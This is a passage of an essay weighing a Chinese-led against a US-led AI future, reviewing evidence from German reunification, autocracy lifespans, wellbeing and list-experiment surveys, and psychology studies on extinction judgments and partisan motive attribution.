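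Even perfect survey data on the public would be weak evidence about the values of whoever ends up ruling. China's leaders have spent decades trying to stamp out belief in ghosts and spirits, so they may differ from ordinary Chinese people on hell as well, but nobody has put these survey questions to members of the Politburo. An American president needs the votes of people who believe in hell, but doesn't have to share that belief.

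### One people under two governments

Rulers can also change what the public wants. The best-known test is Germany, where a communist state governed the east for four decades while the west was a capitalist democracy.

Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for what each person stood to gain. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. The NBER, which published the work, mentions schools that taught the virtues of communism as one possible cause in *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*.

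East Germans' views were moving towards West Germans', and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the two would fully converge in one to two generations. That now looks optimistic, because 27 years after reunification East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and the convergence had slowed significantly. Part of the difference also appears among people born after reunification, which suggests that parents pass it on.

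Communism may not have caused all of the difference between East and West Germany. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two regions already differed on many social and economic measures before the Second World War. The war and the occupying armies then affected them differently. A fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. If they were the people who most disliked communism, those who stayed would have been more favourable to the state even if the regime had never changed anyone's mind.

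The German case offers evidence for both sides of the debate about rival-led futures. Four decades of dictatorship left East and West Germans differing over how much the state should redistribute, which people in democracies often argue about too. This suggests that even a long dictatorship needn't distort its subjects' values beyond recognition. But East Germans moved towards Western views after their government had fallen and they had joined a larger, richer democracy. If a dictatorship led the world, any convergence might be towards its values.

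China is usually compared with Taiwan. Delaney also makes this comparison, saying Taiwan does much better than the mainland on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation, but he gives no data. Taiwan shows that a mostly Chinese-speaking society can become a liberal democracy. It is harder to say how much of the difference between the two the Communist Party caused, because Japan ruled Taiwan for 50 years until 1945, many of the Party's defeated opponents moved there in 1949, and Taiwan became rich much earlier than the mainland.

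Other comparisons between the Chinese and American publics are also hard to interpret. China came last of 24 large countries for charitable giving, at 0.03% of national income against 1.44% in the United States. Delaney gives this comparison little weight. The Nordic countries also rank fairly low, and one reader of his post thought scandals involving the Red Cross had discouraged Chinese donors.

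Korea has split even more sharply than Germany did. South Koreans are more than 20 times richer than North Koreans, and nearly half of North Koreans are malnourished. But nobody can freely survey North Koreans about their values, so Korea is much better evidence that governments affect people's lives than that they affect their values.

### How long autocracies last and how they end

Differences between governments matter less in the long run if bad governments fall. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded what happened to all 280 autocratic regimes in countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ending when there is a change in the basic rules about who can lead it. By this definition, Iran has had two autocracies since 1925, a monarchy and then a theocracy, with no democracy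 in between.

The median autocracy lasted 14 years. Military and strongman regimes lasted only about eight, while monarchies and dominant-party regimes lasted much longer. In any given year, a military regime had about a 13% chance of falling and a monarchy about 2%. At those rates, a military regime would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a century, and a monarchy about 13%. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, already several times longer than the median autocracy lasted.

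More than half of autocratic breakdowns led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. Countries therefore stayed undemocratic for much longer than individual regimes survived. The median undemocratic period was 23 or 28 years, depending on how one measures democracy. More than two thirds of the 16 communist regimes in power in 1988 soon fell. But when the collapsing states broke up, nine of the new states began as autocracies and twelve as democracies, and two of those democracies didn't last.

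Democracy has become more likely since the Cold War, but not steadily. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 states between 1789 and 2016, and finds that breakdowns came in cycles. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for the 19th year in a row.

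If the future resembles the past, this record is a good reason to expect a rival's rule to be temporary. It is much weaker evidence about a regime whose soldiers and officials are loyal AIs. In the longer record, the most common endings were coups and changes guided by the rulers. A regime staffed by loyal AIs would face little risk of a coup, but its rulers could still choose to change the system.

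Geddes and her colleagues found that nearly three quarters of regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that fell to force. They warn that other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

Rulers often have personal reasons to negotiate a transition to democracy. When a party-based regime gave way to democracy, its last leader had an 80% chance of avoiding exile, prison and death, compared with 36% when a new autocracy took over. For strongmen the figures were 36% and 16%, which may be why they rarely agree to leave. AI could make negotiated exits rarer, though still possible, because rulers who expect never to lose power don't need the protection democracy offers.

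### Whether moral progress was bound to spread

Delaney's case for Western leadership relies partly on the claim that past moral progress came from the West. Even if that is true, it matters less if other societies would have made the same progress a little later.

The abolition of slavery is the most important test. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then used its navy and diplomacy to press other countries to do the same. Brazil ended slavery in 1888 and Saudi Arabia in 1962, and it is now illegal almost everywhere. This doesn't show that every society eventually sees that slavery is wrong, because countries that copy or coerce one another aren't independent observations, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. If Britain had pushed as hard for slavery as it did against it, the law might look equally uniform today. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition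 was far from inevitable, though this can't be tested, and gave much of the credit to a campaign that began with a small number of Quakers.

Abolition could also be reversed. Within about a century of freeing its slaves or serfs, much of Europe was under Nazi or Soviet rule, and both regimes put millions of people into forced labour. Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world at the time, so education and wealth did not guarantee that moral progress would last.

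Other changes didn't begin in liberal democracies. Delaney notes that Soviet norms about women were arguably more equal than Western ones early on, with more women in paid work. He also considers the possibility that people develop concern for animals once they have been rich for a while, in which case China may need more time. The Hong Kong figures only partly fit this idea, because people there became more accepting of homosexuality as they grew richer, but more slowly than Canadians did.

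Althaus and Harris classified deaths from intentional mass killing since 1800 by the kind of regime responsible. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60% of the deaths (about 153 million), other authoritarian regimes for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%. They also judged that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities.

These proportions exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Democracies were rare for most of the period, so they had fewer chances to kill. The count also leaves out accidental famines and most of the Atlantic slave trade, which took place before 1800. Althaus and Harris say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to close a gap of about 20 to 1 between totalitarian regimes and democracies.

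The contrast is between totalitarian regimes and democracies, and China today is neither. Althaus and Harris think today's largest authoritarian countries are more pragmatic than the fanatical movements of the past, and that China's territorial aims may be limited to places it claims on historical grounds. The same party ruled China during Mao's worst killings and during the recovery under Deng, and the public's values can hardly have changed as much in so few years as the government's conduct did. In a rival-led future, the character of the few people in charge at lock-in therefore matters more than anything a survey of their country could measure.

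## What wellbeing surveys show about life under authoritarian rule

Surveys of subjective wellbeing ask people to rate their own lives and report their feelings. People in authoritarian countries report higher wellbeing than many people in democracies would guess.

### High scores without free elections

The Gallup World Poll asks around 1,000 people a year in each country to rate their current lives on an imaginary ladder, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, averages the answers from 2023 to 2025 for 147 countries and territories.

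| Place | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7.76 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.82 | 21 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.82 | 22 |
| United States | 6.82 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6.71 | 26 |
| Singapore | 6.59 | 36 |
| Vietnam | 6.43 | 45 |
| China | 6.07 | 65 |
| Hong Kong | 5.57 | 90 |
| India | 4.54 | 116 |
| Afghanistan | 1.45 | 147 |

In wellbeing surveys, two Gulf monarchies score about the same as the United States. China scores three quarters of a point lower than the United States, but slightly higher than South Korea and a point and a half higher than India. The ten highest-scoring countries are all democracies, yet Botswana, which has held elections since independence, scores only 3.46. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller than the range of scores among democracies or among autocracies.

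The ranking probably flatters authoritarian governments as a group, because North Korea, Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Cuba aren't in it.

A different survey, Ipsos' *Global happiness up six points since last year*, ranked China first among 32 countries in 2023. In mainland China, 91% of people described themselves as happy, compared with 86% in Saudi Arabia and 85% in the Netherlands. But one reader of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* pointed out that Ipsos polls online, which misses much of the poorer half of China, whereas Gallup uses telephone and face-to-face interviews.

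Ipsos no longer covers China, but its newer results show that its rankings depend heavily on its method. Ipsos (2026) warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Indonesia came first in that survey, with 85% of respondents saying they were happy, but it ranks 87th on the ladder. India's share fell from 88% to 72% in a single year, which put it level with Great Britain, though Great Britain scores more than two points higher on the ladder. China's first place in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people were happier than the Dutch.

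### Separating the government from income and culture

China is much poorer than the United States, so its lower score may have little to do with its government. In the statistical model that Helliwell and colleagues fit to surveys from 2005 to 2025, doubling a country's income per person goes with a score about 0.2 higher. Scores are also higher where more people say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. A share 30 percentage points higher goes with a score 0.46 higher, the same difference as nearly five times the income.

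The link between feeling free and being happy gives some support to people who expect a freer future to be a happier one. But someone who has never voted may still choose their own job, city and spouse, and tell Gallup they are satisfied with their freedom. Helliwell and colleagues also warn that unmeasured factors could explain some of the results, and that happiness could make people feel freer. Their model has no variable for the type of government. Adding one would still miss any benefit a government brings by making its country richer or less corrupt, because the model compares countries with equal income and corruption.

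Comparing mostly Chinese societies removes some of the cultural differences. Taiwan, a democracy, scores 0.64 points higher than the mainland. It is roughly three times as rich per person, which would account for about half of the gap under the model. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, scores nearly the same as Taiwan. Hong Kong is far richer than the mainland but scores half a point lower. With four places and no clear pattern, it's hard to say whether democracy makes Chinese people happier.

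China offers a different kind of test, since the same party governed throughout the survey period. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) compares six series of surveys. In the longest, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, average life satisfaction fell from 7.29 in 1990 to about 6.5 in 2001. It had risen to 6.85 by 2012, according to *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* (Easterlin, Wang and Wang). China's income per person grew more than fivefold between 1990 and 2015. With that much growth, Easterlin and his co-authors would have expected life satisfaction to rise by at least 0.6 points, based on the differences between rich and poor countries.

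They blame unemployment and the loss of the social safety net. In 1990 most urban workers had jobs for life with state firms, which also provided housing, health care, pensions and often jobs for workers' grown children. The government then restructured these firms to make them more productive. Between 1992–93 and 2004, 50 million of their 78 million workers lost their jobs, and urban collectives laid off another 20 million people. Output still rose sharply, because the state was moving money and staff to a small number of very productive firms. From about 2004 the government slowed the layoffs, health and pension coverage improved, and life satisfaction rose.

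The decline in life satisfaction in China was concentrated among the poor. According to IndustryWeek's *Economic Growth Sows Unhappiness in China*, 65% of people in the lowest income group reported high satisfaction in 1990, but only 42% did in 2010. In the highest income group, the share rose from 68% to 71%.

Life satisfaction in China fell and then recovered under one political system, moving by about three quarters of a point. That is about as large as the present gap between China and the United States, though the two are measured on slightly different scales. People's satisfaction with their freedom to choose the course of their lives hardly changed over the period, so it can't explain the fall or the recovery. Helliwell and colleagues also list China among the biggest gainers on the Cantril ladder since 2006–10, and much of that gain came while the government was tightening its control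 over speech.

Countries that left communism show much the same pattern. Life satisfaction fell by an average of 0.91 points in East Germany, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Russia after communism collapsed. East Germans became less satisfied for a time even though they gained free elections and West German subsidies. China didn't democratise, but life satisfaction there fell nearly as much, by 0.76 points. Both falls came with mass unemployment, which is good evidence that jobs and security affected people's answers more than political rights did, at least in the short run.

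Democracy looks somewhat better over the longer run. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania now score between 6.4 and 6.7, compared with 5.8 for Russia. But Russia is at war, and Kazakhstan, which is also authoritarian, scores 6.6.

### Whether people tell pollsters the truth

The 1990 survey took place the year after the Chinese army shot demonstrators in Beijing. Average life satisfaction was above 7 for every level of education, occupation and income. Easterlin and colleagues find this reassuring because it means the high average didn't come from interviewing too many people from one contented group. But frightened people might also give uniformly high answers.

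Political scientists have a way to test for fear, called a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements and says *how many* it agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Nobody can tell from the number alone whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive statement. But the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who did:

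share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.55 and 1.90, then 65% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

Someone who agrees with all four statements reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. Adding the sensitive statement must also not change how people answer the others. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000.

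Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used list experiments in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. Wealthy, urban, female and younger people hid their views most. According to Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, the 2019 version of that paper estimated confidence in the national government at 66%, while Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) estimated support for Xi Jinping at 65–70%, compared with more than 90% when people in the same surveys were asked directly. Only 8% said they didn't protest because they feared the consequences when asked directly, compared with about 40% in list experiments.

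Other studies find less concealment. A 2016 study that Hickel summarises found a difference of only four points. *In Search of Self-Censorship (2021)* instead counts how often people skip questions about their government. In many authoritarian countries, people skip these questions no more often than people in democracies do. But self-censorship was higher where nobody can compete in elections for the top job, as in China. The test might also miss frightened people who give a flattering answer because skipping the question could look suspicious.

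The people best able to compare their country with others may be the least willing to tell a pollster how it compares. In Kazakhstan, according to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, reminders of surveillance increased self-censorship by 5.3 percentage points more among people who followed international media than among those who didn't. The reminders had almost no effect on people who relied on domestic media.

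All of these studies asked about politics. Telling a pollster that you are unhappy is much less dangerous than saying you oppose Xi Jinping, because unhappiness might come from poor health or a bad marriage. Chinese respondents have also given unwelcome answers on other topics. In 2002, 48% told the Pew Research Center that the economy was somewhat or very bad. Reported life satisfaction fell sharply in the 1990s, which would be odd if people were simply giving the approved answer.

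However, happiness is a political subject in China. Asia Business Daily's *Are Chinese People Happy?* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman discussed the 2023 Ipsos result at a press conference. In RADII's *China Tops Ipsos Global Happiness Ranking, but Some Citizens Disagree*, one internet user joked: "If you're not happy, you're not Chinese." The China Leadership Monitor also raises the concern that some Chinese people treat surveys as tests with right and wrong answers, like the exams on Party ideology they took at school, which could lead them to exaggerate their happiness even if they aren't afraid.

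If a fifth of Chinese respondents, roughly the share who hid their political views in Robinson and Tannenberg's study, each overstated their ladder score by two points, the true average would be 5.67 instead of 6.07, and China would rank around 86th. The true average would fall to India's level only if that fifth exaggerated by nearly eight points on a ten-point scale. Dishonest answers could make China's gap with the United States look much smaller than it is, but they are unlikely to be hiding widespread misery.

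### How much a difference in scores is worth

Comparing these scores with extinction requires knowing where on the ladder a life stops being worth living. The bottom rung is the worst life a person can imagine for themselves, and most people would probably think that worse than no life at all. So the neutral point is somewhere above 0, and raising it makes a given difference in scores more important. If *n* is the neutral point, the loss from replacing American lives with the same number of Chinese lives at present scores, as a share of the loss from extinction, is

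(6.82 − 6.07) / (6.82 − *n*)

The table gives this share for several neutral points, both with China's reported average and with that average lowered by 0.4 points in case Chinese people overstate their wellbeing. The figures for takeover risk use the earlier racing example.

| Neutral point | Loss at reported scores | Largest acceptable rise in takeover risk | Loss if China's score is 0.4 too high | Largest acceptable rise in takeover risk |
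|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 3.0 points | 17% | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 15% | 4.3 points | 24% | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 26% | 7.5 points | 41% | 11.9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 12.0 points | 63% | 19.4 points |

A neutral point of 5 is hard to accept, because it implies that the average Indian, who reports 4.54, would be better off never having lived. Few Indians would agree. At lower neutral points, the reported scores imply that the loss from a Chinese-led future is only a tenth to a quarter of the loss from extinction. That is still large enough to justify a few percentage points of extra takeover risk.

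These figures probably exaggerate how much the Chinese government lowers its citizens' wellbeing, since some of the gap comes from income. The same calculation would give a loss of zero if the United States were competing with Saudi Arabia. The loss would also be zero if only reported wellbeing counted and both countries were expected to grow equally rich. But all of these calculations assume that the respondents are a fair sample of everyone the government affects, and that a future government would treat people roughly as the present one does.

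### People the averages leave out

Uyghurs make up a little under 1% of China's population, so a representative sample of 3,000 people would include about 25 of them. If every Uyghur's score fell from the national average to 0, China's average would fall by only 0.05 points and its ranking would drop from 65th to 69th. The real effect on the figures would be even smaller, because pollsters are unlikely to reach people in detention camps.

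Surveys also leave out the dead, so the tens of millions of civilians who died under Mao could not lower China's 1990 average of 7.29. A government could kill a tenth of its people and, if the survivors recovered, score as well as one that had killed nobody. A high average today is therefore compatible with terrible crimes in the past, and is weak evidence about whether they could happen again.

Delaney forecasts that most people in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would be culturally Han Chinese, because the state may assimilate minorities by force or leave them out when it settles space or creates digital minds. Either outcome would make average wellbeing a better guide to the typical life, but only because it removed the people who had most reason to object. Anyone who cares about rights, or about the minorities themselves, should count that as a loss.

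### Adaptation

Easterlin and colleagues think that rising incomes did little for Chinese life satisfaction partly because people's material aspirations rose too. If people get used to censorship as they do to prosperity, the ladder may understate how much they lose by it. People rate their lives on the ladder by comparing them with the best life they can imagine, so a government that controls what they know about other countries can raise their scores without improving their lives.

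Feelings are harder to influence this way. Gallup also asks whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the day before. In Helliwell and colleagues' model, countries where the share of people satisfied with their freedom is 30 percentage points higher score about 0.12 higher on positive emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1. So freedom seems to be linked to how people feel from day to day, not only to what they think a good life would be.

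Adaptation also has limits. Afghanistan's score has fallen by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 report, and Afghan women rate their lives at 1.26, lower than Afghans in general. War and poverty account for some of this, but the figures show that ladder scores can fall sharply in a disaster, and that people living under a harsh government will sometimes tell a pollster how bad their lives are.

Wellbeing surveys can't settle whether a contented life under a dictator is as good as a contented life in a free country, because people would disagree about that even if every respondent were content and answered honestly.

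### Rulers who no longer need their people

The Chinese government slowed its mass layoffs in 2004, when urban unemployment had become severe, partly because it had to avoid unrest. Much of the wellbeing that people report under authoritarian rule may depend on rulers needing their subjects' work and obedience, and AI could end that need.

In the discussion of his post, Delaney worried that the state would stop looking after people who were no longer economically useful and had no political power. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would probably still share the benefits of AI with them, but he wasn't sure. He would be more surprised if the United States let its people become greatly deprived than if China did.

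Oil states are perhaps the closest examples today of governments that can get rich without their people's labour. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia score 6.8 and Kuwait 6.5, so some rulers share the money even though they depend less on taxing their citizens. But Iraq and Iran score 5.2, the Republic of the Congo 4.5 and Chad 4.4. Wars, sanctions and differences in oil wealth per person explain much of this range. The comparison still suggests that a ruler who doesn't need the people's work may treat them very well or rather badly. It can't show what happens when rulers don't need their people's obedience either, since even the richest oil monarchy has to worry about revolt.

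Wealth might make up for the loss of leverage if rulers shared a little of it. One reader of Delaney's post thought rulers would share, citing dictator games, experiments in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give something. But the sums are small and the players are ordinary people, and the reader admitted not knowing what would happen with enormous sums.

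### Populations a ruler could design

Wellbeing surveys have so far covered only humans, whom no government designed. If most future minds are artificial, with desires their makers chose, even perfect data about humans would describe only a small part of the population. A ruler who wanted good survey results could build minds that reported being happy, whether or not they were.

The methods for catching dishonest answers would also fail. A list experiment protects people because nobody can see which statements they agreed with. A government that could read a digital mind directly would know which ones it agreed with, and the mind might be aware of this. Researchers could still learn something by studying how such minds worked, but only if the government let them.

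Surveys of people in Riyadh or Shanghai are good evidence that authoritarian rule doesn't by itself make ordinary human lives miserable, and that its effects on reported wellbeing have often been smaller than those of poverty, unemployment or war. They provide almost no evidence about which kinds of minds a ruler would choose to create. A ruler could, without giving anything up, fill the future with minds that enjoyed their existence far more than people in Finland do, or he could fill it with minds that suffered because suffering made them work harder.

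## Psychology experiments on judging extinction and rival nations

Comparing a rival's victory with extinction requires judging how bad each would be, and psychologists have studied these two judgments separately. Both shift with things that arguably shouldn't matter much, such as how a question is worded or which side people belong to.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit expected most people to reject his view that the step from near-extinction to extinction matters most. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. They replaced Parfit's wars with unspecified catastrophes and cut the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse,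 and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no deaths and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. They counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants read a version in which the victims were zebras, and others read one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Some read a reminder that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. Others read that this future would be better than today in every way, with no war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people through effective altruism and existential risk groups who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and gave them the plain and utopian versions.

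| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, most people disagreed with him. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that sympathy for the victims is part of the reason, although the effect of sterilisation on the American sample wasn't statistically significant. The reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who agreed with him. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

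The jump from the reminder to the utopian version is the result most relevant to rival-led futures, because it suggests that many people find extinction uniquely bad only if the lost future would have been very good. The utopian version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may explain part of the jump. But in an earlier survey of 183 Americans from the same research, people who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51), so how much they value survival seems to depend on what follows it. A useful follow-up would add an outcome in which everyone survives under a permanent dictatorship, and ask participants whether it is closer to a free future or to extinction.

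The people focused on existential risk mostly judged extinction uniquely bad even when the question didn't describe a good future. They may think survival matters whatever follows, or they may have assumed that a surviving humanity would do well, which is the point in dispute. Only 28 of them answered the plain version and 37 the utopian one, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in China and the United States in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About 70% of the 143 Chinese participants and 69% of the 185 Americans said that extinction within about a century would be bad. The comparison is rough because the researchers dropped 29% of the Chinese sample for failing an attention check, compared with 7% of the American sample. Still, the results show no sign that the two publics disagree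 about extinction.

The median American participant said extinction would have to be 30% likely this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. But people's priorities don't seem to depend much on these thresholds. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't lead participants to give extinction more priority over other issues.

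The researchers also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method behind the racing calculations in earlier sections. The training didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. A government therefore couldn't use a poll like this to learn how much takeover risk its citizens would accept to keep a rival from leading.

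### Love for one's own side, hate for the other

What a government would do with unchecked power depends on what it wants, so judging a rival partly means guessing its motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied how people do this in real conflicts. They asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans how much either their own party or the other one acted out of love for its own members or hatred of its opponents. They also asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7 for the Americans and 1 to 4 for the Israelis and Palestinians.

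| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought that love mattered more on their own side and hate mattered more on the other, so they can't all be right. Palestinians rated their love for Palestine as a motive at 3.34, and Israelis rated the same motive at 2.23. The figures don't show who is mistaken, because people may flatter themselves as well as misjudge their enemies. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error.

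In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who blamed more of the Palestinian violence on hate were less willing to negotiate and more likely to think that Palestinians' basic character can't change. The correlations were modest (−0.23 and 0.27). If Americans and Chinese people see each other this way, they will probably overestimate both how cruelly the rival would rule and how long its cruelty would last.

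Even an error of this kind of only five percentage points could more than double the extra takeover risk that seems worth taking. In the earlier example of a permanent tyranny worth −2, a 15% chance of tyranny under the rival justified up to 20.8 percentage points of extra takeover risk. If the true chance is 10%, the limit falls to 9.6 points.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, studied two samples of American partisans, with 635 and 641 people. In both, those who felt more threatened by the other party viewed its motives more negatively but didn't view their own party's more positively. The threat people felt also predicted their views three months later. It isn't clear whether people see hatred because they feel threatened or feel threatened because they see hatred. If people judge rival nations as they judge rival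 parties, someone could misjudge China out of alarm without being patriotic. That may describe many longtermists better than nationalism does.

Favouritism towards compatriots is widespread but fairly weak. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people played a game in which each player decided how many of 10 units of money to give to a partner and kept the rest. The partner received double the gift and faced the same choice. People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or strangers in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference averaged 0.22 standard deviations, and was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. People favoured compatriots just as much when their choices were private, so they weren't only protecting their reputations.

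The players seemed to want to help their compatriots more than to hurt foreigners, though the game gave them no direct way to hurt anyone. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties, and found that hostility to the other group can also matter, depending partly on how strong the enmity is. A game with an anonymous foreigner may therefore understate how hostile people would be to a rival they feared.

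None of these experiments asked participants to compare governments, which have records people can examine. Anyone who thought in 1940 that hatred drove the Nazis was right, whatever their nationality.

### Longtermists on China and the United States

Karnofsky warned that people are overconfident about who the good guys are. In 2025, a writer who was neither American nor Chinese published a LessWrong post called *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government). The writer thought that people such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, treated it as an axiom that CCP AGI would be worse, and asked whether anyone had written a justification.

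Most of the replies gave reasons that an outsider could check. One said that Chinese censorship would hide early signs of dangerous AI, and that courts, journalists and voters can restrain an American leader. Another asked where China's AI safety organisations were, and someone cited a 2024 report describing a Chinese discussion of AI safety that was smaller than the American one but sometimes covered extinction. A commenter on the other side expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally. A reply pointed out that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could still change their country's direction.

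One reply comes closer to the pattern in the experiments. Waytz and colleagues describe a related habit of blaming one's own group's bad behaviour on circumstances and the other group's on its character. The commenter calls Donald Trump's election an accident of a badly designed voting system, but treats the camps for Uyghurs and the crackdown in Hong Kong as evidence of the Party's character. In fairness, the commenter calls Barack Obama's election an accident too, and American voters can replace a president, while Chinese citizens can't replace the Party. But if a bad voting system excuses Americans for their leaders, having no vote should excuse Chinese people even more.

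In a LessWrong discussion that October, one participant described hearing the same person give different reasons to different audiences. The person's main worry was once that Chinese leadership would make an AI takeover more likely, and another time that China's values would produce a worse future. The participant guessed that people usually pick whichever reason will persuade their listener. A second participant's experience didn't match this. Two others said they held both reasons, and one of them attributed about two fifths of the harm to takeover risk and three fifths to a worse future.

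Having two reasons isn't a sign of bias, since one raises *p* in the expected-value formula and the other lowers *B*. But a person who really relies on both should become less keen to beat China when either one weakens. If their enthusiasm never changes, they probably reached the conclusion before they had the reasons.

Delaney, who isn't American but has many American friends, asked in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* whether his support for the United States was "just selfish". He assessed the Chinese Communist Party's record trait by trait and decided that some common complaints matter less in the long run than they seem to, but he still preferred the United States. The check was worthwhile, but any bias he had could have affected it, because he chose and scored the traits himself, partly from his own impressions.

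Longtermists and people who write for them disagree about how a future led by China would compare with one led by the West. Wei Dai might slightly prefer a future led by the Party. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that it matters much who leads once someone controls a technological singularity, a burst of progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. He argues this partly because a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less need for repression. A third writer asked on LessWrong in June 2026 whether a Chinese victory would be much worse. Their first instinct was a firm yes, which they attributed partly to a media culture suspicious of non-Western states, but after collecting evidence they concluded that it would not be much worse.

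Fear of the Chinese Communist Party is not only a Western prejudice. In an EA Forum thread titled *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner worried that AGI could become the most powerful tool of government humanity has seen. A dissident has their own reasons to dislike the Party, but these don't include bias against a foreign nation.

Some Americans may even be biased against their own government. The partisans in Waytz and colleagues' study saw hatred in the other American party, so an American's view of a US-led future may depend on who is president. Several people in these debates rate the current administration much lower than the country's institutions.

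### Evidence of bias about what China wants

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery argues that people who warn about a Chinese victory in AI shift between three fears: that China might conquer the West, that it might win so much prestige that other countries copy its system, or that it might merely make its own regime impossible to overthrow. He thinks the fear of conquest has little basis. China has one foreign military base, while the United States has over 700. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and has settled most of its border disputes in central and south-east Asia peacefully, often taking the smaller part of the land. A reader suggested that people see the word "communist" and assume that the Party wants to export revolution, as the Soviet Union once did.

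If Panickssery is right, a Chinese lead might leave much of the world governing itself, and a future led by China would be worth more than people who expect conquest think. But he raises a good objection to his own view. In 1895 a European could have dismissed American industry because the country had almost no army, yet within a few decades the Americans were dismantling European empires. Another reader thought that any China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world. That reader could also ask what the United States would do with one. Past restraint is weak evidence of how either country would behave if nobody could stop it.

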